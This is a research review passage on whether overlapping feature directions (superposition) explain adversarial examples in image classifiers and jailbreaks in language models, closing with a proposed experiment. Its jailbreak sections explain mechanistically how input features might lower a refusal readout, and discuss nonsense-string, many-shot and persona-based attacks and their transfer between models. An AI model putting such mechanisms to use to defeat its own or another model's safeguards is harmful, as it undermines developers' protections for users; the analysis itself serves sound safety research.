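In an image classifier, many layers separate the pixels from the class directions, so the simple formula no longer gives the best change to the input. Stevinson and colleagues therefore tested a weaker prediction. They added a narrow layer just before the output of a vision transformer. For each successful attack, they measured how much the altered pixels raised or lowered each class score and compared these changes with the pattern predicted from the class directions. They left out the original and target classes, since an attack changes those scores by definition. An attack that turned a truck into a car, for example, also lowered the score for horse and raised the score for ship, as expected from the angles between the class directions.

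| Bottleneck dimensions for the 10 classes of CIFAR-10 | Correlation with the predicted pattern | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

The correlation falls as the bottleneck widens, as the interference account predicts. A ResNet-50 with a two-dimensional bottleneck had a correlation of 0.80 despite reaching 94.5 percent accuracy on ordinary images, so the correlation doesn't depend on the narrowest network's poor accuracy.

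However, some of this trend would appear whatever caused the attacks. A successful attack has to move the activation at least partly towards the target class and away from the original one. A random direction that meets this condition has an average cosine of 0.64 with the predicted direction in two dimensions, but only 0.26 in ten. The comparison is rough because the measure leaves out two classes. Still, 0.64 is a fairer baseline than zero for the narrowest network, and its 0.89 is well above that.

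The last column of the table is stronger evidence against the idea that overlap between classes is the main cause. Widening the bottleneck removed most of the overlap, but accuracy under attack stayed between 11 and 14 percent. Overlap between class directions predicts which other classes an attack disturbs, but it hardly affects whether the attack succeeds. Accuracy on blurred or noisy images did improve with a wider bottleneck, and Stevinson and colleagues use this difference to argue that the vulnerability to attack is not just a result of reduced capacity. The figures also suggest that most of the vulnerability comes from something other than overlap between classes, which could be interference in earlier layers or an unrelated cause.

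Weight decay can have the same effect as a bottleneck. Under the second view, it favours short feature vectors that rely on one another. Stevinson and colleagues trained the same kind of classifier without a bottleneck and increased the weight decay from 0.1 to 2.0. The number of principal components needed to capture 95 percent of the variation in the 384-dimensional layer's activations fell from 29 to 6. The correlation between attacks and the predicted pattern rose from 0.14 to 0.79. The researchers warn that a standard training method may create vulnerabilities by accident. That is plausible, but the correlation measures how closely attacks follow the geometry, not how many succeed, and the bottleneck experiment showed that the two can differ.

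### A "3" and a "0" that become a "5"

The experiment closest to the hypothesis is in Wilkinson and Anley's *A Preliminary Investigation Into Interpretable Adversarial Attacks Through Feature Interference in Superposition*, an undated study from the security company NCC Group that cites research from 2025. They propose that training puts little pressure on a network to correct interference between features that never occur together, so an attacker could activate a target concept with an unusual mixture of other concepts.

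The experiment used a network trained to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard set of single-digit images. The first layer learned features such as a loop in the upper part of the image. The network then split into two branches. One passed the features straight to the final classification layer. The other first compressed them into two dimensions and then tried to recover them, using the same kind of threshold as the toy networks. The branches shared the first and final layers, so any difference between their answers had to come from the compression.

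On ordinary digits, the direct branch was slightly more accurate than the compressed one (95.81 percent versus 94.34 percent). But the compressed branch had nearly 40 features in a plane, many of them almost parallel. The features for the digit 5 lay between those for 3 and those for 0.

Wilkinson and Anley first added the image that most strongly activates one feature of a 3 to the image that most strongly activates one feature of a 0. In the compressed branch, the two vectors summed to one that pointed towards the features for 5. After decompression, four features for 5 became active, and the branch classified the combined image as a 5 with high confidence. The direct branch gave no digit a high score, but 3 scored highest.

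They then drew a mixture of a 3 and a 0 by hand, using only black and white pixels. It activated three features in the first layer, one for 0 and two for 3. The compressed branch again classified it as a 5, while the direct branch classified it as a 3. This is the failure described at the start, in which A and B together look like C.

The comparison between branches makes this good evidence that an unseen combination can produce a false concept through overlap alone. However, the conditions strongly favoured this kind of error, with only two dimensions for 40 features. A mixture of a 3 and a 0 also has no correct label, and the network has to choose one of the ten digits. "5" is a strange answer because nothing in the image suggests it, but even the direct branch could be half right at best.

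Small perturbations like those in the other studies usually require precise control over every pixel, and a camera or printer can destroy them. This attack should survive such changes because it combines recognisable concepts that activate the network's normal feature detectors. It is also easier to notice, though people might not recognise an odd mixture of harmless things as an attack. Wilkinson and Anley don't claim that their mechanism explains ordinary adversarial perturbations. Likewise, evidence that superposition makes a network vulnerable to small perturbations doesn't show that a few ordinary concepts can fool it.

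### Would four features be enough in Gemma?

Whether such an attack could work in a larger network depends on how much that network's features overlap. Wilkinson and Anley first trained toy networks with up to about 1,000 dimensions and measured each feature's largest positive overlap with any other. As the networks got wider, the average fell to about 8 degrees from perpendicular (a cosine of 0.14), then rose to about 12 degrees (0.21). Wilkinson and Anley could not explain the rise.

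They then examined a dictionary of about 65,000 features from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. For each feature at layer 20, they ranked all the others by cosine similarity. The highest cosine averaged 0.49, and the 27th highest averaged 0.25. Since four times 0.25 is 1, they inferred that any four of a feature's 27 closest neighbours could together activate it at least as strongly as a genuine occurrence would.

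The sum is correct only if all four neighbours are active at the same strength as a genuine target, and a threshold magnifies any shortfall. If the threshold subtracts 0.5 from the readout, a genuine target at strength 1 leaves 0.5.

| Strength of each of the four neighbours | Readout of the target | After the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

One reason to choose a threshold of this size is that the closest neighbour alone would produce a readout of about 0.49 whenever it was active at full strength. If that interference were harmful, the model would constantly make the same mistake on ordinary text, so training would have to remove it with a threshold or in some other way. For example, the model could use a separate reading direction, which a comparison between dictionary directions can't detect.

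Alternatively, most of this overlap may be between related concepts rather than interference between unrelated ones. The smallest Gemma 2 model has 2,304 dimensions. If its 65,000 feature directions were random, each would have a cosine of only about 0.09 with its closest neighbour. The measured average is more than five times as large, so random packing explains little of it. The 27 closest neighbours are also the features most likely to have related meanings, or to be versions of one concept that the SAE has split. If four features related to snow are active, the model is right to register some evidence of winter too.

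Wilkinson and Anley say further research would have to separate overlap between related meanings from overlap between unrelated features. They also note that in a transformer, attention would have to bring the chosen features together at one token. The count therefore shows that some SAE directions overlap substantially, but not that four unrelated concepts can imitate a fifth. A better test would exclude neighbours with related meanings, measure how strongly features are normally active, and then check whether the model behaves as if the target were present.

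### Predictive but fragile features

The best-known rival explanation of adversarial examples doesn't require overlapping directions. Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that classifiers rely partly on non-robust features, which are patterns that help predict the correct answer on ordinary data but that a small perturbation can change. For example, a faint texture might be more common in pictures of cats. A network could correctly learn to treat that texture as evidence of a cat, and an attacker could then mislead it by adding the texture to a picture of a dog.

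In their main experiment, they altered images so that a network would mislabel them, then trained a new network on the altered images with those wrong labels. The new network still classified unaltered images correctly, so the adversarial alterations must have contained patterns useful for the real task, not just meaningless noise. Gorton and Lewis reply that superposition could also produce this result, because an attack that works through interference activates a combination of useful features. Stevinson and colleagues suggest that the same feature can be robust when its direction is perpendicular to those that decide the answer and fragile when it overlaps with them.

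Both explanations can be right. In the task with known evidence, every input counts towards its class by definition, and the researchers recalculated the correct answer after each attack. Misleading patterns in the data therefore can't explain the errors, and interference alone was enough to cause them. In the image classifiers, removing most of the overlap between classes left the networks almost as vulnerable as before, as we would expect if they relied on fragile patterns in the images.

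Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary. To see how a network can be vulnerable without it, suppose a classifier adds up 1,000 inputs, each with a weight of 1/√1000, and represents nothing else. Changing every input by 0.01 in the harmful direction adds up to a change of 0.32 in the total, even though no two features share a direction.

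### Training against attacks

If overlap makes networks vulnerable, training them on attacked inputs should reduce the overlap, and in toy networks it does. But only strong attacks remove it completely. Elhage and colleagues needed changes as large as 80 percent of the input vector's length, which would no longer count as small perturbations.

Less superposition also means that the network represents fewer features. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* repeated the setup with 100 features in 20 dimensions to find out which features a network drops. When all features had equal strength, adversarial training made the network drop those with more positive interference and keep those closest to an antipodal arrangement. In a second experiment, 30 features had a maximum strength of 6, and the other 70, which stood for non-robust features, had a maximum of 0.2. Adversarial training made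 the network drop exactly those 70 at all four sparsity levels, while ordinary training kept all 100 features at the two highest sparsity levels.

The paper concludes that networks become robust by abandoning non-robust features, so they have fewer features to store in superposition. But the design of the second experiment nearly guarantees this result. At the highest sparsity level, an attack had a length of about 0.9, more than four times the maximum strength of a weak feature. The attacker could completely erase or imitate a weak feature, whatever its direction, so the feature was of little use to a robust network.

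In larger networks, adversarial training doesn't always reduce the number of features. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, estimated this number with SAEs. They calculated each SAE feature's share of the total activation, then the number of equally active features that would give the same spread. The count is 100 if 100 features are equally active, and lower if a few of them dominate.

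In networks distinguishing two classes, adversarial training raised the number of features to as much as twice its original value. With ten classes, the number fell by up to 60 percent. Wider networks tended to gain features, and the narrowest ones lost them. Within a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the number halved in some early layers and rose up to fourfold in later ones. Bereska and colleagues conclude that networks with spare capacity add defensive features, while those without it have to drop features.

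Bereska and colleagues present this as evidence against the idea that superposition causes vulnerability. It contradicts the prediction that a network always becomes more robust by storing fewer features. But their count doesn't measure the angles between features, and a network with spare dimensions could add features without adding harmful overlap. Their results also fit those from the toy networks, which had five features for every dimension and therefore little spare capacity. The count also depends on the quality of the SAE, and they recommend using it only for comparisons.

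A network without spare capacity therefore loses features if it gives up superposition to become more robust. Gorton and Lewis describe superposition as a way for a network to do the work of a much larger one. Adding dimensions avoids the loss of features but makes the network much larger. Stevinson and colleagues' small classifiers resisted every attack when they had one dimension per class, but Llama 3 8B would need about 31 times as many dimensions as it has just to give each token in its vocabulary a perpendicular output direction.

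## Does direction sharing explain failures and attacks in language models?

If overlapping directions make a language model vulnerable to attack, they should also cause ordinary mistakes. A harmless question can combine concepts just as an attack can, and it has a correct answer to compare with the model's. Most of the useful evidence therefore comes from harmless text.

### Overlap and failed combinations

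In *Adversarial Concept Search*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked whether the overlap between two concepts predicts how well a model combines them. They estimated a vector for each concept without showing the model the combined input. For two concepts, their score rises with the absolute value of the cosine between the vectors, so positive and negative overlap count the same. If overlap disrupts the combination, the score should correlate negatively with correct answers.

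| Task | Example of concepts combined | Correlation of overlap with correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN commands, 24 small transformers | "jump" and "twice" | −0.28 to +0.05 |
| Two-step questions, Llama 3.2 3B | The author of *1984* and the birth year of George Orwell | −0.21 |
| Facts in ten languages, Llama 3.2 3B | The capital of Spain and the Spanish language | −0.29 to −0.08 |

In SCAN, a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. Lu and colleagues trained networks with 8 to 64 dimensions on between 4 and 80 percent of the possible commands. The three positive correlations came from networks that already answered more than 99 percent of the test commands correctly. Training on more commands also brought the concept vectors closer to perpendicular, as we would expect if overlap is harmful when a network has to combine concepts freely.

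The researchers kept only two-step questions where Llama could answer each step separately. A correlation of −0.21 accounts for about 4 percent of the variation in correctness, but it can still help identify difficult questions. If half of all answers were correct and accuracy fell steadily with overlap, accuracy would be roughly 58 percent for the half of the questions with less overlap and 42 percent for the rest. The paper also reports a correlation of −0.855, calculated after averaging results within groups of questions with similar overlap. Averaging removes most of the differences between individual questions, so this figure greatly overstates how well overlap predicts a single answer.

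The language test measured how much a fact's vector, taken from the English question, overlapped with a subspace for the target language. Ranking questions by this overlap picked out errors better than chance in all ten languages. On a standard measure of ranking quality, Dutch scored 0.42, compared with 0.22 for a random order. The gain was smaller for Korean, which scored 0.77 compared with 0.71.

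The result for two-step questions depends on a correction. Activations cluster by type of prompt, and the offset shared by activations in a cluster can dominate their cosine similarity. The correlation was +0.18 before Lu and colleagues subtracted the cluster averages and −0.21 afterward. The correction is reasonable, and the expected relation also appeared without it when they compared only questions from the same pair of clusters. But they identified the clusters by looking at plots and tested only one language model, so the finding needs replication.

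This is the most direct evidence that overlap is associated with failed combinations in a language model. It is weak evidence about concepts that never occur together, because Lu and colleagues did not count co-occurrences in the training data, and *1984* and George Orwell must appear together in thousands of texts. If anything, the result fits poorly with the view that overlap between correlated concepts helps, and they leave open when it helps and when it harms. They also did not change any angles, so a fact that the model knows poorly might have both more overlap and more errors without one causing the other.

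### Steering a model with unrelated concepts

In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025) intervened on Pythia-70M and GPT-2 Small. They looked for pairs of SAE features whose directions overlap even though their meanings seem unrelated. GPT-4o-mini wrote a short description of each feature, and a second program measured how similar the descriptions were. An overlapping pair qualified if its descriptions were dissimilar.

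In the main experiment, the researchers added a multiple of one feature's direction to the model's activations and measured whether words associated with the other feature became more likely. In Pythia-70M, for example, adding a direction for certain surnames made "Berlin" and "London" more likely to follow "In the next week, we will go to". For comparison, they steered with random features and with features that overlap little with the target. The effect grew with the cosine between the two features' directions, even after they accounted for how similar the features' descriptions were.

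Part of this result follows from geometry. If two directions have a cosine of 0.4, adding 10 units along one also adds 4 units along the other. The experiment shows that later layers respond to those 4 units. It does not show that ordinary text ever activates the surname feature strongly enough to matter.

A second method steered along gradients calculated from the tokens that most activate the overlapping feature. The effects were about ten times as large but hardly depended on the cosine. The target's own gradient also worked less well than the gradients of the unrelated features. Overlap between SAE directions does not explain this pattern.

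In the experiment closest to normal use, Gong and colleagues changed only the text. They put a short snippet in front of an unfinished sentence and counted how often a word from a target category, such as places, entered the model's 30 most likely next words. For three larger models, they chose the snippets using the overlaps they had found in the two small ones. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often high-overlap tokens succeeded than random ones.

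| Target | Pythia-70M | GPT-2 Small | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 3.7 |
| Numbers | 0.9 | −4.4 | 1.3 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| Science | −5.5 | 4.2 | 2.1 | 0.3 | 6.0 |
| People | −3.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 0.3 | 2.3 |
| Animals | −1.3 | −3.4 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Emotions | 5.5 | 3.1 | −1.4 | 0.4 | 4.5 |
| Colours | −3.9 | −1.4 | 1.0 | −2.1 | 0.6 |
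| Times | 4.0 | 10.1 | −0.4 | 1.5 | −0.8 |

In the larger models, high-overlap tokens had an advantage over random ones in 20 of 24 cases, but the average advantage was only 1.5 points. Gong and colleagues consider it strong for places, numbers and science, three of the eight categories. Text about the target itself usually had a much larger effect. For places in Llama 3.1 8B, such text succeeded 34 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for high-overlap tokens and 18 percent for random ones.

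The effect should be most reliable in the two small models, because the researchers measured the overlaps there. But in these models, high-overlap tokens did worse than random ones in 7 of 16 cases, and the average for Pythia-70M is slightly below zero. Something about the chosen tokens seems to carry over to larger models, but these figures give little reason to think it is overlap.

Gradient steering was far more successful in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. For places, names and emotions, it moved relevant words into the top ten predictions more than 95 percent of the time. But the researchers tuned the steering strength to get this result. Steering also requires access to a model's internal values, while an ordinary user can change only the text.

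### Whether the pairs really never occur together

Gong and colleagues chose pairs with dissimilar descriptions. They did not count co-occurrences, so some of the paired concepts may occur together.

The researchers' follow-up suggests that some of the pairs are associated. Two language models checked 459,229 overlapping pairs that the small models share, and at least one of them found a plausible connection in 27.7 percent. One pair combined prisons with statistics, and texts about prisons often contain statistics. In another test, GPT-5-mini compared overlapping pairs with pairs that had similarly unrelated descriptions but little overlap, and it judged the overlapping pair more closely related 64.3 percent of the time. Both models in the first test called Beethoven and expressions of frustration unrelated, but the researchers suggest that the two concepts may occur together because of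 the composer's deafness.

Other pairs of features respond to words that share a spelling but not a subject. For example, one feature responds to playing cards and another to economic studies by an author named Card. If a network receives the same token in both cases, this could lead it to give the two features similar directions, even if card games and economics never appear in the same text.

More than 70 percent of the pairs remain unexplained. Some may be pairs of concepts that never occur together, but a large positive cosine makes this less likely, because ordinary text containing one concept would then raise the readout of the absent one. The SAE may also have created some of the overlap by mixing features. A simple first step would be to count how often both features in a pair are active in the training data, which is possible for Pythia because its training data are public.

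### Explanations of jailbreaks

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI assistant to comply with a request its developers trained it to refuse. Some are readable stories or role-plays, while others are strings of apparent nonsense found by automatic search. The conjecture about direction sharing is most attractive for the nonsense strings, because their meaning doesn't seem to explain their effect.

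For example, a hypothetical model might refuse whenever its readout for "harmful request" exceeds 0.5. A harmful request produces a readout of 0.8. If the input also activates three unrelated features at strength 1, whose directions each have a cosine of −0.15 with the "harmful request" direction, the readout falls to 0.35 and the model complies. Training would not have corrected this error if the four features had never been active together.

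Interference can also raise the readout. If a harmless request produces a readout of 0.2, three features with cosines of +0.15 raise it to 0.65, and the model refuses for no visible reason. So if interference explains jailbreaks, we should also see unexplained refusals of harmless requests that combine unusual subjects, which researchers could look for without attacking a model.

Marks and colleagues instead suspect that nonsense strings exploit "bugs" in the language model that corrupt its portrayal of the assistant, much as an author might get a character drunk to change the character's behavior. They doubt that the model assigns a higher probability to its assistant character helping someone because that person typed such a string. Attackers search for strings that make the reply open with agreement. After such an opening, the model continues the reply as that of an assistant who is complying.

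The bugs in this account are unspecified, so interference could be one of them. The two explanations differ more clearly on readable attacks. Marks and colleagues argue that many-shot jailbreaks, which show the model many examples of the assistant complying, work because the examples are overwhelming evidence about the assistant's character. This explanation doesn't require unrelated directions to overlap.

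Some evidence from inside models supports the persona account. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, found a direction that tracks how closely a model's behaviour matches its usual assistant persona. Steering models away from the assistant end made them more likely to identify as something else. Keeping activations within a fixed range along this direction made models more resistant to attacks that assign a different persona. Wang et al. (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found that a "toxic persona" feature had the most control over broad misbehaviour after harmful fine-tuning. That experiment changed the model's weights rather than its prompt, but it supports the idea that persona features control behaviour. Neither result explains why a nonsense string works, since interference could also push activations along a persona direction.

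A third explanation, which Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt set out in 2023, is that attacks succeed because of flaws in safety training itself. Developers train a model both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful ones, and an attack can set these objectives against each other. Safety training also covers a narrower range of inputs than the rest of training. A model may correctly interpret a request in a rare language even though its training included few refusals in that language.

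| Explanation | Inputs that should work | What should prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Interference | Combinations whose directions overlap with features that control refusal, whatever they mean | Removing the overlap or reading along different directions |
| Persona | Inputs that suggest the assistant would comply, or that make its reply begin that way | Keeping the model in its usual character |
| Safety training | Inputs unlike the safety examples, or ones that set helpfulness against refusal | Broader safety examples and clearer priorities |

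All three could be true of different attacks, or of different stages of one attack. They are easy to confuse because any combination of concepts that never occurs in the training data is also unlike the examples used in safety training. If an unusual combination defeats a safeguard, the failure is consistent with both interference and poor generalisation. Researchers could separate the two by comparing combinations that are equally unusual but differ in overlap, but none of the jailbreak studies described here does this.

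### Getting the features to one position

The invented example above assumes that all four features are active at the same token. If they are at different places in a prompt, they do not interfere until attention brings them together. An attention head adds this vector to the activation at position t:

Σ αₜₛ M hₛ, where the sum runs over the current position and all earlier ones

Here hₛ is the activation at position s, αₜₛ is the share of the head's attention that goes to that position, and M is a fixed matrix. The shares add up to 1.

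This makes an attack harder. The head may ignore a concept that is irrelevant to the current token, and if it attends to several concepts, it weakens each of them. In the earlier calculation for Gemma, four features, each with a cosine of 0.25 to a fifth, together gave a readout of 1, the same as the fifth feature itself. If the four are at different tokens and one head divides its attention equally among them, each arrives at a quarter of its strength. The total readout is then 0.25, provided M leaves directions and lengths unchanged. To make up the difference, an attacker would need other heads to add to the readout or M to amplify it.

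M also changes the angles between directions. The interference at position t depends on the dot product between the target's reading direction and Mvᵢ, not vᵢ. Two features that overlap in one layer may be perpendicular after attention has moved them, or the reverse. So a table of cosines from a single SAE cannot show which concepts in a prompt will interfere.

Adding a direction to the activations avoids this obstacle, which may be why direct steering had a stronger effect than text snippets on Gong and colleagues' main measure. On a second measure, which counts only the probability of the target's own top words, the relative increase was much larger. These words can start with a very small probability, so a large relative increase does not necessarily change what the model writes.

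Attention does move some irrelevant concepts. *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* (2024) tested 13 models and found that words in a prompt influence unrelated parts of the answer, which the paper calls semantic leakage. For example, if a prompt says someone likes yellow, the model may make that person a school bus driver. *Guilt by Association* (2026) compared prompts such as "He likes koalas. His favorite food is" with the same prompts without the first sentence. The leakage persisted even when the prompt said Henry liked koalas and then asked about Michael's favorite food.

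These mistakes show that a concept can affect an unrelated answer. But yellow and school buses are closely associated, so the mistakes look like learned associations applied in the wrong place. They are not evidence about concepts that never occur together, which attention is less likely to have learned to connect.

Interference might also disrupt attention, since where a head attends depends on a comparison of directions at different positions. Researchers writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series on interpretability, describe a related problem called interference weights. When two layers both store features in superposition, the weights between them also connect unrelated features. These connections do not help the model, and one hypothesis is that they contribute to adversarial examples. A search for nonsense strings works on the whole network, so it could exploit any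 interference in attention without the attacker knowing which features are involved. For the same reason, no one can tell from a successful string alone how it works.

### Why attacks might transfer between models

The final link in the hypothesis is that attacks transfer between models because models trained on similar data develop similar overlaps. In Stevinson and colleagues' toy networks, this happened when correlations in the data largely determined the angles between features.

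In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) studied jailbreak transfer across 20 open language models with 500 million to 70 billion parameters. They gave every model the same 10,000 harmless prompts and, for each prompt, listed the 100 others with the closest activations. They measured the similarity of two models by how much their lists overlapped. Among the 190 pairs of models, none with very similar representations showed weak transfer, but some dissimilar pairs also showed strong transfer.

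Angell and colleagues then trained some models further to make them more similar to others, and attacks transferred better. This is stronger evidence than the correlation, although such training also changes a model's behaviour, not only its representations. They conclude that jailbreaks exploit a flaw in how models represent text, not just gaps in safety training, but say the specific mechanism is unknown. Similar models may have learned from similar data, which could give them the same gaps in safety training as well as the same overlaps.

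Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis in 2024, and expect models to converge further as they become more capable, even when their designs and training data differ. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that common measures of similarity rise simply because networks are wider or deeper. When they corrected for this by comparing each score with scores from random permutations, most of the apparent convergence in global structure disappeared. Models still matched in which items were neighbours, but not in the distances between them.

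*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) notes that mutual nearest neighbours is among the measures that still show a clear trend with scale after this correction. Angell and colleagues used that kind of measure, so the criticism does not undermine their result, but it does weaken the inference from similar representations to shared interference. Two models might both place "December" closest to "Christmas", with a cosine of 0.1 in one and 0.5 in the other. Their nearest neighbours would match exactly, but a threshold could remove the interference in the first model and not in the second. The measure also compares whole prompts, whereas the hypothesis is about directions for individual concepts.

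*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) found that changes to an image's pixels can transfer between image classifiers, while changes made directly to one classifier's internal representations transfer little or not at all. This is compatible with the classifiers having the same overlaps between concepts, because two networks can have the same angles between directions but different coordinates, so that only the pixels are common to both. Language models have text as their common input, but Gong and colleagues' text snippets transferred only weakly on average.

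### The missing experiment

Studies so far have either tested overlap without counting how often the concepts co-occur, or tested attacks without measuring overlap. No published study seems to have chosen concept pairs by both overlap and co-occurrence, put them together in harmless text, and compared a language model's errors on that text with its errors on matched controls.

Work on models that connect images and text comes closest. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) calculates the PMI of concept pairs in a large collection of captioned images, then compares accuracy on the pairs with the highest and lowest PMI. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) builds tests from object combinations that never appear together in the training data. A study of language models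 could use the same methods to choose concept pairs, and also measure how much their directions overlap.

It would need a model with public training data and four groups of concept pairs. The concepts in all the groups should be equally common and equally unrelated in meaning.

| | Occur together in training | Never occur together in training |
|---|---|---|
| Little overlap | Group 1 | Group 2 |
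| Large overlap | Group 3 | Group 4 |

If new combinations are difficult regardless of their geometry, groups 2 and 4 should both have more errors. If overlap is harmful regardless of the training data, groups 3 and 4 should both have more errors. The hypothesis predicts an additional increase in group 4, because training has had no chance to correct the errors there.

The choice of pairs also has to distinguish concepts that co-occur less often than chance predicts from concepts that never co-occur because they are rare. If two independent concepts each appear in one of every 10,000 passages in a corpus of a billion passages, we would expect ten passages to contain both, and finding none would be very unlikely by chance. For much rarer concepts, we would expect to find none even if the concepts were independent. The experiment should include both kinds of pairs, since the hypothesis covers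 both.

Each test would combine two concepts in an ordinary request with a checkable answer. For example, researchers could ask a model to summarise a short text about both subjects or answer a factual question about one of them. The controls would use sentences of the same form and length that contain only one of the concepts. Because cosines between SAE directions can mislead, researchers would also need to confirm that both features are active at the same position and measure how each affects later readouts. If errors rose in group 4, researchers could remove the overlapping component at that position and check whether the model then answered correctly.

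The experiment would have to be large. Suppose the effect is about as big as the average for text snippets in the larger models, and errors rise from 20 to 22 percent. Detecting that difference between just two groups by the usual statistical standards takes about 6,500 prompts in each. Harmless requests are easy to produce in such numbers, and they could also test the conjecture about jailbreaks. If interference affects the features that control refusal, the model should wrongly refuse more requests in the groups whose concepts overlap with those features.
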